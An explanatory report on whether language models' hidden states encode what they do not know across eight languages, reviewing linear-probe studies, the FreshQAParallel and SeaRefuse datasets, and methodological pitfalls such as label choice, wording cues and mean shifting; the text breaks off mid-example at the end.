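# Whether language models internally represent what they do not know, across languages

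## What a knowledge boundary is and how a probe reads hidden states

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text from everything before it. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing and picks up many facts, but it also writes fluent answers to questions for which it has no facts. Researchers call an answer a hallucination when it is false or has no basis in what the model learned. A model's knowledge boundary is the line between the questions it can answer correctly from its training and the questions it cannot. Most research on that boundary uses English. This report is about whether models represent the boundary internally, in the numbers they compute while reading a question, and whether they do so in other languages too.

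The question "When did Google release ChatGPT?" has no correct answer, because OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (Xiao, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses it as an example from a set of questions available in eight languages, including English and Lao. Lao is a low-resource language, meaning that models see little text in it during training. A model might correct the mistake when asked in English but invent a date when asked in Lao. Its internal numbers after the Lao question may look just as they would after a question without a mistake, or they may differ in a regular way, as they do in English, but the difference does not affect the answer.

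A model "registers" that it cannot answer a question if its internal state after unanswerable questions differs from its state after answerable ones consistently enough for a simple classifier to tell them apart. This does not imply that the model is aware of anything, although several papers in this field use the terms "self-awareness" and "cognition".

### Where the boundary lies

The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) defines knowledge boundaries formally. It treats a piece of knowledge as a set of question–answer pairs, one for each way of asking for the same fact. A model passes on a pair if the probability it gives the answer, P(answer | question), exceeds a threshold ε. Knowledge lies inside the outward boundary if the model passes for every tested wording. It lies inside the wider parametric boundary, so called because the model's parameters must contain the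 knowledge, if the model passes for at least one possible wording. Facts that people know but the model fails on for every wording lie outside the parametric boundary, and things that nobody knows lie further out.

This scheme also covers translations if each one counts as another way of asking the same question. A fact that a model gives in English but misses in Lao is then inside the parametric boundary but outside the outward one, so a person who writes only in Lao would not get it from the model.

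Other definitions are based on confidence. *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models* (Wang and Lu, 2026) uses a reinforcement-learning agent to search for questions that a model can or cannot "confidently answer". But a model can be confident in a wrong answer, and this is the case that matters most for hallucination.

### Four meanings of "unknown"

Experiments need labelled examples, and studies put the label "unknown" on four different things.

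A false-premise question assumes something untrue, as the question about Google does. Xiao and colleagues told their annotators that "How many humans have landed on Mars?" is not a false-premise question, since the answer is zero. It would be one if it asked how many people landed with the first crewed mission in 2020, because there was no such mission.

A question about a non-existent entity is worded like an ordinary question but names a person, place or event that the researchers made up, so no model could answer it. With false statements, such as "The giant anteater is a fish", the classifier's task is to separate them from true ones. A study can also label as unknown whatever the model under test gets wrong. *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Who directed the film House Arrest?" The answer is Harry Winer, and the question counts as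 known if the model reliably produces his name, and unknown otherwise.

*A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes test sets that use the same "known" and "unknown" labels for every model from test sets that derive the labels from each model's own answers. Fixed sets usually take their "known" questions from sources like Wikipedia, assuming that a model retains the content of its training text. Li and colleagues point out that this assumption often fails. It presumably fails more often in languages with little training text.

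These differences affect what a successful classifier has found. A model can detect the falsehood about anteaters, or the one about Google and ChatGPT, only if it holds the correct fact. A detector that works on false statements or false premises has therefore picked up something the model knows, which is nearly the opposite of a gap in its knowledge. With invented entities, the detector may respond only to an unfamiliar name, a possibility that experiments on entity-recognition features examine directly. Labels from a model's own errors follow the boundary most closely, but obscure questions are hard for every model, so a detector trained on these labels may pick up general difficulty.

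### Hidden states and linear probes

A model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers. In Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, d is 4,096. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it received (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024, *Truth is Universal*). The vector for a token after a given layer is that token's hidden state at that layer. The model computes probabilities for the next token from the last token's vector after the final layer.

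Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so only the hidden state of a question's last token can reflect the whole question. Most of the studies here read that state, which the model computes before it writes any of the answer.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as "answerable", from a hidden state. A linear probe computes

score = w·x + b

where x is the hidden state, w is a list of d weights and b is a single number. The product w·x multiplies each number in the hidden state by its weight and adds up the results. A score above zero means "answerable" and a score below zero means "unanswerable". Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe cuts that space with a flat surface at right angles to w.

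To train a probe, researchers run the model on labeled questions and store the hidden states from one layer, leaving the model unchanged. They then find the w and b that best separate the two groups. Logistic regression, a common method, converts the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and picks the w and b that make the correct labels most probable. With 4,096 weights and a few hundred questions, a probe can fit almost any labels on its training set, even random ones, so only its results on new questions are informative.

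The source language is the language of the training questions. Same-language accuracy, also called in-distribution accuracy, is the share of new questions in the source language that the probe classifies correctly. A zero-shot transfer test applies the same w and b to a target language with no labelled examples in the probe's training data. If accuracy stays high, the two languages share a signal that the probe can read along a single direction.

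AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a random answerable question a higher score than a random unanswerable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't depend on where zero lies on the scale, and this matters across languages. Suppose each Lao hidden state equalled its English counterpart plus one fixed vector v. Every score would then shift by w·v, leaving the ranking and AUROC unchanged. But a large enough shift would push all Lao questions to one side of zero, and accuracy on a balanced test would fall to 50%. Bürger and colleagues found this problem within English. Their classifier made about 200 errors on statements about cities, all of them false statements classified as true, even though the AUROC on that dataset was 1.0.

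Some detectors also report a probability, which can be badly calibrated even when the detector ranks questions well. If a detector is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. To measure calibration error, researchers group answers into bands by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps.

### Information that is present and information that the model uses

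A probe that works on new questions shows that the hidden state contains information about the label in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The model may still not use that information. Researchers found w from outside the model, and the later layers may ignore that direction. The probe may also have learned something that only correlates with the label in the training data. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change the hidden state along that direction and check whether the output changes.

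A model's own reports are also a poor guide to what it knows. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that correctly answered a question about a brown, fibrous type of coal (lignite) but claimed ignorance when "Do you know the answer?" preceded the same question. On another question, the model admitted ignorance when asked plainly but made up a detailed answer when asked the "do you know" version. These cases are hand-picked, so they show only that such mismatches happen.

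### Work on English, 2022 to 2024

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic asked whether models of up to 52 billion parameters can predict their own success. They added an output that estimates P(IK), or "I know", which is the probability that the model will answer a given question correctly. To train it, they had the model answer each question many times and used the share of correct answers as the target. This method fine-tuned the model for the task, whereas a probe leaves the model unchanged.

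After training on trivia questions alone, P(IK) still helped to separate the arithmetic, coding and story-completion problems that the model could solve from those it could not, though its calibration on them was poor. To check whether the model was only learning how hard a question is in general, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different training data. Each predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's, but the effect was small.

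*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) used statements instead of questions. As Bürger and colleagues recount, Azaria and Mitchell fed a model true and false statements on several topics and trained a small neural network to classify them from the model's hidden states, which it did with high accuracy. All the training statements were affirmative, and Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) later showed that the classifier failed on statements containing "not". They concluded that it had learned a feature that correlated with truth only in the training data.

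Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, answered part of this worry. A linear probe they trained on both affirmative and negated statements about one topic also worked on other topics and on new types of statement. They supported this with interventions on the hidden states and concluded that sufficiently large models represent truth linearly. Their "mass-mean" probe computes its weights w directly, as the average hidden state of the true statements minus the average for the false ones. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, later built a one-layer toy model that shows how such a direction could arise. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, separating true from false helps to predict the text that follows.

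Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, returned to questions and read the risk before the model answered. Their probe was a small non-linear network on the last token of the query, and their main model was Llama-2-7B. They ran two tests:

- Queries about BBC news from 2020, which the model had probably seen in training, against queries about news from 2024, which it could not have seen. Accuracy was about 80%. The two sets matched in length and general meaning, but names and events that date a headline may still have helped the probe.
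- Queries from 15 kinds of task, with labels based on the quality of the model's own responses. Accuracy averaged 84.32%. When Ji and colleagues simply asked the model whether it could answer accurately, it nearly always claimed that it could.

Two other results limit what we can conclude from the 84% figure. Transfer between tasks was weak: a probe trained on question answering reached 65.1% on translation, and one trained on translation reached only 37.5% on question answering. Hidden states from a different model, Mistral-7B, also predicted Llama-2's hallucinations in question answering almost as well as Llama-2's own did (81.0% against 82.55%). Much of the signal must therefore come from features of the question that both models represent, so the objection about general difficulty applies here too. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues in its subtitle that internal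 states mainly reflect the recall of knowledge.

### First steps beyond English

German came in as a side test. Bürger and colleagues set out to explain why probes for affirmative statements fail on negated ones, and they modelled the hidden state of a statement as

x ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, while t_P points toward true for affirmative statements and toward false for negated ones. True and false statements therefore differ along t_G + t_P when they are affirmative and along t_G − t_P when they are negated. A probe trained only on affirmative statements finds t_G + t_P. If t_G and t_P are about equally long, the two combined directions are at right angles, and this probe cannot separate true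 negated statements from false ones. Training on both kinds of statement isolates t_G.

The team then translated the first 50 statements of each of six English datasets into German, along with their negations, for a total of 600 statements. The first author, a native speaker, checked the translations. Their classifier, trained only on English, was "only a few percentage points" less accurate on the German statements, and German added no significant third dimension to the two that t_G and t_P span.

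This is evidence of transfer, but between two languages that make it easier. German is closely related to English and has plenty of training text, and the statements are short and full of names that barely change in translation ("Die Stadt Ajmer liegt in Russland"). Lao uses a different alphabet and has much less training text. The test also used false statements, so it doesn't show whether the result holds for questions that a model cannot answer.

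Liang and colleagues tested models on questions in Chinese and English. GPT-3.5 wrote the questions and their answers from passages in each language's Wikipedia. Each of five models, from three families, answered every question five times. A question counted as known if all five answers passed a consistency check and as unknown if all five failed. A linear probe on the last token of the question then predicted the label with a maximum accuracy above 85% in most setups, and the signal grew quickly from the early to the middle layers. Questions with mixed results received neither label, so the accuracy figure covers only the clearer cases.

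It also provides little evidence about differences between languages, because Liang and colleagues don't report the probe's accuracy separately for Chinese and English, or any test of a probe trained on one language and applied to the other. They break down results by language only for DreamCatcher, a labelling tool that combines the probe's score with measures of consistency. DreamCatcher agreed with a human annotator on 86% of English items and 77% of Chinese items. With 100 items per language, this gap could be due to chance. If it is real, it points to a problem for all multilingual work of this kind, since worse labels in one language can by themselves make a probe look less accurate there.

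### Three phases of multilingual processing

*How Do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (Zhao et al., 2024) offers one explanation for why a direction from one language might work in another. As Xiao and colleagues summarise it, a model first processes the input in the language of the question, then does its main processing in the middle layers in English or another "anchor" language, and returns to the original language to write its output. If so, the hidden states of an English question and its Lao translation should be far apart in the first layers, move closer together in the middle and separate again near the end.

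Researchers disagree about what the middle layers represent. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue that these layers are centred on English. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final decoding step to a hidden state from an earlier layer to find the word closest to that state. While Llama-3.1-70B was writing a French sentence about a boat, its middle layers decoded to "water" before the model output "eau". Across many sentences, the share of words that decoded to English first varied by model. For Mandarin output, it was 71% in Gemma-2-27B, which was trained mainly on English, and 41% in Aya-23-35B, which was trained on 23 languages. Most of these words were nouns and verbs. Grammatical words rarely decoded to English first in Aya or Llama.

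The logit lens can only return words, so a state that represented the concept of water in no particular language would still be decoded as a word from some language. In a model trained mostly on English, that word might well be English. Schut and colleagues also have evidence that does not depend on decoding. They added vectors to the hidden states to steer a model towards a topic. When the output was not in English, vectors from English text worked better than vectors from text in the output language.

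By contrast, Wendler and colleagues (2024) found support for a language-neutral concept space in tests where the model produced a single token. Some results from Schut and colleagues also fit a partly language-neutral space. When they blended the hidden states for the same fact in two languages, such as the capital of Canada in English and Dutch, accuracy stayed between the levels for the two languages. We would expect this if a hidden state were roughly the sum of a part for the fact and a part for the language.

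Both views predict that probes transfer best in the middle layers. If those layers are centred on English, a probe trained on English should transfer better than one trained on another language, whereas if they are neutral, no training language should have an advantage.

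## Probing true- and false-premise questions in eight languages

Xiao and colleagues, from Alibaba's DAMO Academy and Durham University, tested how well probes transfer across a much wider range of languages than English and German. They presented the work at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Their slides begin with the question "When did Apple release M6 chip?" In English, the model replies that it doesn't know, because Apple has not yet released an M6 chip. In Indonesian, it gives the date 13 March 2025. Their experiments test whether the hidden states after such questions differ between languages as much as the answers do.

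### Building the three datasets

The main dataset, FreshQAParallel, extends FreshQA, an English set that *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced to test models on current facts. FreshQA has 600 questions, 150 of each of four types. Some have answers that never change, such as the breed of dog that Queen Elizabeth II kept. Others have answers that change over several years (how many vehicle models Tesla offers) or within a year (Brad Pitt's most recent film). The remaining 150 have a false premise. One asks in which round Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, where he did not play.

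Xiao and colleagues had annotators write a version of every question with the opposite premise by hand, which doubled the set to 1,200. For example, "When did Google release ChatGPT?" became "When did OpenAI release ChatGPT?" Making a true premise false was harder because there are so many ways to do it, and the new question had to stay on the same topic and remain plausible. OpenAI's GPT-4o often failed at this and once turned the QS World Ranking of universities into a "Hogwarts Ranking". The team used GPT-4o to translate the finished questions into Chinese, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian, Malay, Khmer and Lao, and linguists on the team checked the translations. The full set has 9,600 questions across the eight languages.

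Under the instructions to annotators, "How many children does Leonardo DiCaprio have?" is not a false-premise question, and neither is the question about humans on Mars. "How old is Leonardo DiCaprio's second kid?" is one, because it assumes he has at least two children. "Who was the US president in 2035" also has a false premise, because it treats a future date as past. A question about the president in 2024 does not, even if the model was trained in 2023 and would have to look up the answer.

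The next dataset, SeaRefuse, covers English, Chinese, Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese and asks about things that don't exist. GPT-4o invented names for people, places, organisations, events and works of art. Xiao and colleagues then made unanswerable questions in two ways:

- By swapping. A program found the named entities in questions that people had written for existing datasets, and replaced one of them with an invented name of the same type. Linguists checked the test questions and repaired awkward ones. This part of the test set has 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions per language.
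- By generation. GPT-4o wrote a 120-word story about an invented entity and then four factual questions based on the story. This part has 500 answerable and 500 unanswerable questions per language, or 483 of each in Vietnamese.

The answerable questions in both parts come from existing question-answering datasets. SeaRefuse also has 64,075 training questions, about 10,000 to 15,000 per language. Each language has its own training questions, taken from sources in that language rather than translated from the other languages.

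TrueFalseMultiLang contains statements instead of questions. GPT-4o translated Azaria and Mitchell's true and false statements on six topics into Spanish, German, Italian, Portuguese, French, Indonesian and Thai, and linguists again checked the results. Including English, the dataset has 6,085 statements in each of eight languages, or 48,680 in total. Xiao and colleagues use it mainly to study the geometry of the hidden states, and their main probing results come from the premise questions.

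### One probe for each layer and language

For each question, the team stored the hidden state of the last token at every layer. They trained a separate linear probe for each combination of layer and language, which makes 224 probes for the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B and eight languages. They tested each probe on new questions in its own language and, with no further training, on questions in every other language. This gives 64 accuracies per layer, 8 for the same language and 56 for transfer to another language.

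Xiao and colleagues mainly tested Qwen2.5-7B, from Alibaba, and Llama-3.1-8B. They also tested two larger Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 72 billion parameters, to see whether the findings depend on size. All four models date from 2024. They report the same overall pattern in both families, at every size, and in base models as well as versions tuned to follow instructions.

They also compared probes that read only a question's last token with probes that read the average of the hidden states of all its tokens. Last-token probes averaged 86.77% accuracy in the language they were trained on and 83.95% in other languages. With averaged hidden states, same-language accuracy was almost unchanged at 86.12%, but transfer accuracy fell to 79.52%. A likely reason is that earlier tokens carry more information about particular words, which differ between languages. Xiao and colleagues do not name the model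 or the layer behind these four averages.

### Results by layer

In Qwen2.5-7B, transfer between languages was worst at layer 3 and best at layer 19. Xiao and colleagues report accuracies at both layers for every pair of languages except those with Lao. Averaged over the other seven languages, the probes' accuracy outside their training language rose from 57% at layer 3 to 81% at layer 19, while accuracy in the training language rose only from 84% to 85%.

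Probes transferred best between languages in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B and in slightly higher layers of the Qwen models. In both families, accuracy in other languages dropped again towards the last layers. Xiao and colleagues take this as direct evidence for the three-phase account of multilingual processing.

The results at layer 3 support part of that account. Probes there transferred well between Indonesian and Malay, reaching 80% in both directions. These languages are closely related and share an alphabet and many words, so a probe that relies on features of individual words could work for both. By layer 19, probes also transferred between languages with little vocabulary in common. For example, a probe trained on Thai reached 86% on Chinese.

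But the average of 57% exaggerates how little the languages share at layer 3. The probe trained on Chinese scored between 25% and 28% on each of the other six languages. A quarter of the questions in FreshQA have a false premise, so a probe that labels every question false-premise scores 25%. A probe that had merely lost the signal would not fail so uniformly. The Khmer probe made the opposite error. It scored between 74% and 76% on all seven languages, including Khmer, which is what a probe scores by labeling every question true-premise.

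A fixed offset between languages would cause the errors the Chinese probe makes, and mean shifting is designed to correct such offsets. AUROC would show how much of the ranking is preserved at layer 3, but Xiao and colleagues report accuracy instead.

### How far the results lie above guessing

Given the values near 25% and 75%, the main experiments seem to use translations of the original 600 questions, without the hand-written opposites. Half of the questions in FreshQAParallel have a false premise, so a probe that gave every question the same label would score 50% on it. Xiao and colleagues also mention about 480 training questions per run, which is 80% of 600. They report separate results for Qwen2.5-14B on what they call the augmented version, which they describe as "much more difficult". The accuracies they mark for this version lie between 65.8% and 72.2%, while the same model reaches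 more than 88% in several languages in the main experiments.

If the averages of 86.77% and 83.95% also come from the original questions, we should compare them with the 75% that a probe could get without reading the question, rather than with 50%. The gains are then about 12 and 9 points instead of 37 and 34. The English probe's 79% on Khmer is only 4 points above that 75% baseline.

The lower accuracies on the augmented set are in some ways better evidence. The highest, 72.2%, is 22 points above guessing. The augmented set is also a stricter test, because each question has a partner on the same topic with the opposite label, so a probe can't succeed by learning that questions about award winners tend to have true premises and questions about tennis tend to have false ones. Some of the signal remains under this control, but a detector that is wrong on more than a quarter of questions is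 much weaker than the main results suggest.

### High- and low-resource languages

Xiao and colleagues find that probes trained on high-resource languages, which have a lot of training text, have the best same-language accuracy but transfer poorly to low-resource languages. For example, the English probe's accuracy at layer 19 falls from 89% on English to 79% on Khmer. Probes trained on Khmer lose much less accuracy when tested on other languages. They conclude that the features that separate true- and false-premise questions in a low-resource language also exist in high-resource languages, but not the other way round.

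The table gives the accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B, with averages calculated from the results for individual pairs.

| Language | Own probe, layer 3 | Own probe, layer 19 | Its probe on the other six, layer 19 | The other six probes on it, layer 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 87% | 89% | 82% | 83% |
| Chinese | 91% | 88% | 81% | 82% |
| Vietnamese | 86% | 84% | 81% | 81% |
| Thai | 82% | 85% | 85% | 79% |
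| Khmer | 76% | 81% | 79% | 76% |
| Indonesian | 83% | 85% | 80% | 84% |
| Malay | 81% | 86% | 82% | 83% |

Khmer is clearly the hardest language to transfer to, but the asymmetry between Khmer and English is less clear. The English probe scores 79% on Khmer and the Khmer probe scores 80% on English, so accuracy is almost equal in the two directions. They look different only when each score is compared with the probe's accuracy in its own language, which is 89% for English and 81% for Khmer.

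A probe trained on the target language provides a baseline for each result. On Khmer, that baseline is 81%, so the English probe loses only two points by coming from another language. The other eight points of its fall from 89% on English to 79% on Khmer remain even when the probe is trained on Khmer. Perhaps Qwen2.5-7B processes Khmer questions less well, or retrieves fewer of the relevant facts when the question is in Khmer. Transfer from Khmer to English loses more, with the Khmer probe scoring nine points below the English probe on English.

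On average, the Khmer probe is the weakest of the seven on other languages. Xiao and colleagues say that Khmer shows the best *relative* transferability, which is correct if we compare the probe's 79% on other languages with its 81% on Khmer. They also say that it performs consistently across all layers, but at layer 3 it does so by accepting nearly every premise. Their linear projection experiments are better evidence for the asymmetry.

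At layer 19, the probe trained on Thai transfers best. It averages 85% accuracy on the other six languages, and on Khmer it matches Khmer's own probe at 81%. The probes trained on English and Chinese, the likely anchor languages for Qwen, average 82% and 81%. The English probe has no visible advantage, which fits a language-neutral space better than one centred on English. However, this is only one layer of one model, and the differences are small for the size of the test. Each run trains on 480 of the 600 questions and tests on about 120, so an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of about three points.

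### What premise labels leave out

The slides describe the probe's task as classifying "whether the question is answerable or not". The FreshQA labels record whether the premise is true, which is slightly different, because a model may be unable to answer a question whose premise is true.

FreshQA deliberately includes many true-premise questions that models can't answer from memory. Vu and colleagues tested models without a search engine on questions about fast-changing or recent facts, and GPT-4 never got more than 15% of them right, even under lenient marking. All the fast-changing questions count as true-premise questions. Under the annotators' rule, the question about the US president in 2024 does too, although a model trained in 2023 can't know the answer. A perfect detector of what a model doesn't know would flag these questions, but the probing test would count each flag as an error.

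The reverse problem arises when a model lacks the facts it would need to spot a false premise. If the name ChatGPT never appeared in its training data, the model has no basis for treating "When did Google release ChatGPT?" differently from "When did OpenAI release ChatGPT?" Both questions lie beyond its knowledge boundary but carry opposite labels, which would lower the probe's accuracy. Results from Vu and colleagues show the same dependence on knowledge in models' answers. Under lenient marking, GPT-4, whose training data mostly ended in September 2021, rejected 66.9% of all false premises but 83.9% of those about facts from before 2022.

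The lower accuracy in Khmer could therefore mean either that the model has a weaker internal signal that something is wrong with a question, or that the signal works equally well but the model can't retrieve the facts it needs to spot the false premise. Accuracy on premise labels can't distinguish between these explanations, which call for different remedies.

Premise labels can also become outdated. Vu and colleagues class "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" as a false-premise question while he has no spouse, and say it will become a fast-changing one if he marries again. The question about Apple's M6 chip would stop being a false-premise question once Apple released the chip. Anyone who repeats these experiments on newer models therefore has to check the labels again, or some correct probe predictions will look wrong because the model's knowledge is more recent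 than the dataset.

### Labels that cannot move with the language

A question with a false premise in English has the same false premise in Thai, so Xiao and colleagues could reuse each label in all eight languages. This makes the comparison clean, because every language has the same questions in the same proportions. But a model's knowledge boundary may differ between languages, and the shared labels don't capture those differences.

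A model may be able to answer a true-premise question in English but not in Khmer, yet the question is labeled "true premise" in both languages. A probe that correctly separated what the model knows from what it doesn't would classify the question differently in the two languages, and the test would count the Khmer result as a mistake. High transfer therefore shows that the hidden states represent premises similarly across languages, but not that the model represents gaps in its knowledge that exist in only one language.

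SeaRefuse avoids translation by using different questions for each language. Its labels still depend on whether an entity exists, regardless of the model or language. An obscure but real town counts as answerable even if the model has no information about it in Thai. To track what a model knows in each language, researchers would have to label questions separately in each language from the model's own answers. Liang and colleagues did this for Chinese and English but did not run a transfer test.

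### What the wording gives away

A probe may also succeed because the text of a question gives away its label, with no help from anything the model knows. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a way to measure this. It compares a probe with two reference points. The floor is the score that a classifier gets from a simple description of the text, without any language model. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could get from the full input. The result is the share of the distance between them that the probe covers:

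share = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For true and false statements, the simple description is the set of short runs of words and letters in a statement. Garg trained several kinds of classifier on these features, chose the best on held-out training examples and tested it once on new statements. The ceiling for such data is unknown, because deciding whether a statement is true takes knowledge that the text doesn't contain. Garg therefore set it to 1, which can only lower a positive share. The floor is a lower estimate, since a better text classifier might score higher, which would lower the share further.

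Garg applied the method to the datasets that Marks and Tegmark used for their truth probes. On most of them, a classifier could learn little from the wording alone. This floor was 46% for statements about cities and 53% for statements about companies, where guessing gives about 50%. But it reached 97% and 99% on two datasets of number comparisons. A classifier can learn, for example, that a sentence with "ninety" before "is larger than" is probably true, without comparing the two numbers. High probe accuracy on those two datasets is therefore almost no evidence about what the model represents.

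Marks and Tegmark's claim had better support from transfer tests, in which a probe is trained on one kind of statement and tested on another. A text classifier trained on both sets of number comparisons scored 49% on statements about Spanish–English translation. The published probes, trained on the same data, scored 97%, which closes 94% of the gap between the text classifier and a perfect score: (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49). In another test, the training data were statements about cities and their negations, and the test data were negated statements about translation. The text classifier scored 50%, and the probes scored 96% and 99% on two sizes of Llama-2.

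Some transfers were less successful. Text classifiers trained on "larger than" statements got every "smaller than" statement wrong, because the wording cue they had learned now predicted the opposite of the correct answer. The published probes scored 7% on this test with the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 55% with the 70-billion-parameter version. The smaller model's probe had apparently learned something close to the wording cue. Garg does not calculate a share for such cases, because a floor far below chance is not a sensible starting point.

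These results are for English datasets other than those of Xiao and colleagues, who report no text-only baseline. The method needs only texts, labels and the split between training and test data, so it would be easy to apply to their released datasets. On TrueFalseMultiLang, whose statements resemble most of Marks and Tegmark's, a text-only baseline would probably have low accuracy.

The SeaRefuse results are more worrying because the probes may have detected writing style. Probes on Qwen2.5-7B separated the dataset's answerable and unanswerable questions with 97% accuracy in English, 96% in Indonesian, 95% in Vietnamese, 94% in Chinese and 93% in Thai. In five-sixths of the test set, GPT-4o wrote the unanswerable questions and the answerable ones came from existing datasets. A classifier that recognised GPT-4o's style perfectly and guessed on the remaining sixth would score about 92%. The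 training questions were made by swapping names, so a probe might not learn this style, although GPT-4o also invented the names.

Garg found a comparable problem in a study of whether Llama-2-Chat represents its users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Language models had written the training conversations, and a classifier that used only the text scored between 92% and 98%, about as high as the published probes. For three of the four attributes, Garg also trained a text classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's. Its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so it had partly learned GPT-3.5's writing style.

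The wording of the original FreshQA questions may also hint at whether a premise is true. FreshQA's writers produced the false-premise questions as a separate category. Questions with "most recent" or "current" are often of the fast-changing type, and so have true premises, while a false premise usually requires a specific event or date. The early-layer results suggest that such cues help the probe. At layer 3 of 28, the Chinese probe reached 91% on Chinese, more than the 88% it reached at layer 19. The model had probably not yet recalled the facts it needed to reject a premise. Early layers could also carry a general signal of how difficult a question is.

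Marks and Tegmark used transfer to another dataset to control for wording. Transfer to another language controls for spelling, since few runs of letters in an English question recur in its Khmer translation apart from digits and some names, but it doesn't control for phrases whose meaning survives translation, such as "most recent". If a model represents that phrase similarly in both languages, an English probe that relies on it will transfer to Khmer without detecting any false premise. A text classifier trained on English letters and tested on Khmer ones would miss this shortcut and produce a misleadingly low floor. Training and testing the text classifier within English, on the same questions as the probe, would give a better estimate. Pairs such as the Google and OpenAI versions of the ChatGPT question provide a stronger control, because a phrase that appears in both versions cannot predict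 which one has the false premise.

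## Mapping one language's hidden states onto another's

The transfer tests applied a probe trained on one language to the unaltered hidden states of another. Xiao and colleagues also tried correcting the target-language states before applying the probe, without changing the model or the probe. They conclude that the differences between languages follow "a linear structure". This could mean at least three things, each of which needs different evidence.

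The weakest claim is that each language has its own linear boundary between answerable and unanswerable questions. Some weights w and threshold b separate the two in Lao, but those weights may be unrelated to the ones that work in English. High accuracy when training and testing on the same language supports only this claim.

A stronger claim is that the boundaries are parallel but offset, so all languages share the direction w and differ only in b. An English probe would then rank Lao questions correctly but might put the threshold between the two groups in the wrong place.

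The most ambitious claim is that one matrix W turns the whole hidden state of any Lao question into the state of its English translation, so every English probe would work in Lao after multiplication by W. The boundaries no longer have to be parallel, because a matrix can rotate and stretch the states. This flexibility also makes the claim hard to test, because W has so many free entries that it can make a probe for one label work in Lao even if the rest of the state doesn't match.

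### The discriminant plots

Xiao and colleagues first looked for structure with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which finds the axes that best separate labelled groups relative to the spread within each group. They took layer-19 states from Qwen2.5-7B for their true and false statements in eight languages and fitted LDA three times, labelling the statements by language, then by the combination of topic and truth, then by truth alone. They plotted the statements in three dimensions, using axes from all three analyses. The languages lie side by side in parallel arrangements, and a nearly horizontal plane separates true from false statements whatever the topic. Their plots for questions about invented entities look similar.

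These plots are weak evidence because LDA used the labels to find one axis that separates languages and another that separates true statements from false ones. Suppose that true and false statements differ along a vector t₁ in English, t₂ in German and so on, and that all eight vectors are at right angles to each other. The languages then share no truth direction, but the sum w = t₁ + t₂ + … + t₈ still has a positive dot product with each vector, since w·t₁ = t₁·t₁ and likewise for the others. If the spread within each group is small, an axis along w places true statements above false ones in all eight languages. The plot would look much like the published one, even though an English probe would do no better than guessing on German.

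Overfitting may also exaggerate the separation in the plots. The dataset has only 6,085 different statements, and each hidden state in this model has 3,584 numbers, so LDA could partly separate even random labels on the statements it was fitted to. Fitting the truth axis on seven languages and plotting the eighth would be more informative. That amounts to a zero-shot transfer test, so the transfer accuracies are already better evidence than the plots.

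### Mean shifting

Mean shifting assumes that a question's state in the target language equals its state in the source language plus a fixed vector:

x_t = x_s + v

If this holds for every question, it also holds for the averages, so the offset is v = μ_t − μ_s. Adding μ_s − μ_t to each target state removes the offset and doesn't require labels showing which target questions are answerable.

For a linear probe, the correction has a very simple effect. The score of a shifted state is

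w·(x_t + μ_s − μ_t) + b = w·x_t + [b + w·(μ_s − μ_t)]

Mean shifting adds the same amount to a linear probe's score for every question in the target language, so it changes the probe's effective threshold but not its AUROC.

A two-dimensional example shows when this is enough. It has four questions, and the English probe uses the first number of each state as its score, so w = (1, 0) and b = 0.

| Question | English | Lao, offset | Lao, rotated and offset | Rotated Lao after mean shifting |
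|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable 1 | (1, 2) | (5, 5) | (2, 4) | (−2, 1) |
| Answerable 2 | (1, −2) | (5, 1) | (6, 4) | (2, 1) |
| Unanswerable 1 | (−1, 2) | (3, 5) | (2, 2) | (−2, −1) |
| Unanswerable 2 | (−1, −2) | (3, 1) | (6, 2) | (2, −1) |

In the offset case, every Lao state is the English one plus (4, 3). The probe's scores are 5, 5, 3 and 3, so it classifies all four questions as answerable, which is correct for two of them. The Lao average is (4, 3) and the English average is (0, 0). Subtracting the difference, (4, 3), from each Lao state recovers the English states, and the probe then classifies every question correctly.

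In the rotated case, Lao still has a perfect linear boundary, but it runs in another direction. The second number is 4 for answerable questions and 2 for unanswerable ones, while the probe reads only the first. Mean shifting changes the scores to −2, 2, −2 and 2, which is still half right. A matrix fitted to the centred states, meaning the states after subtraction of their average, solves the problem:

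W = [0 −1; 1 0], which takes (u, v) to (v, −u)

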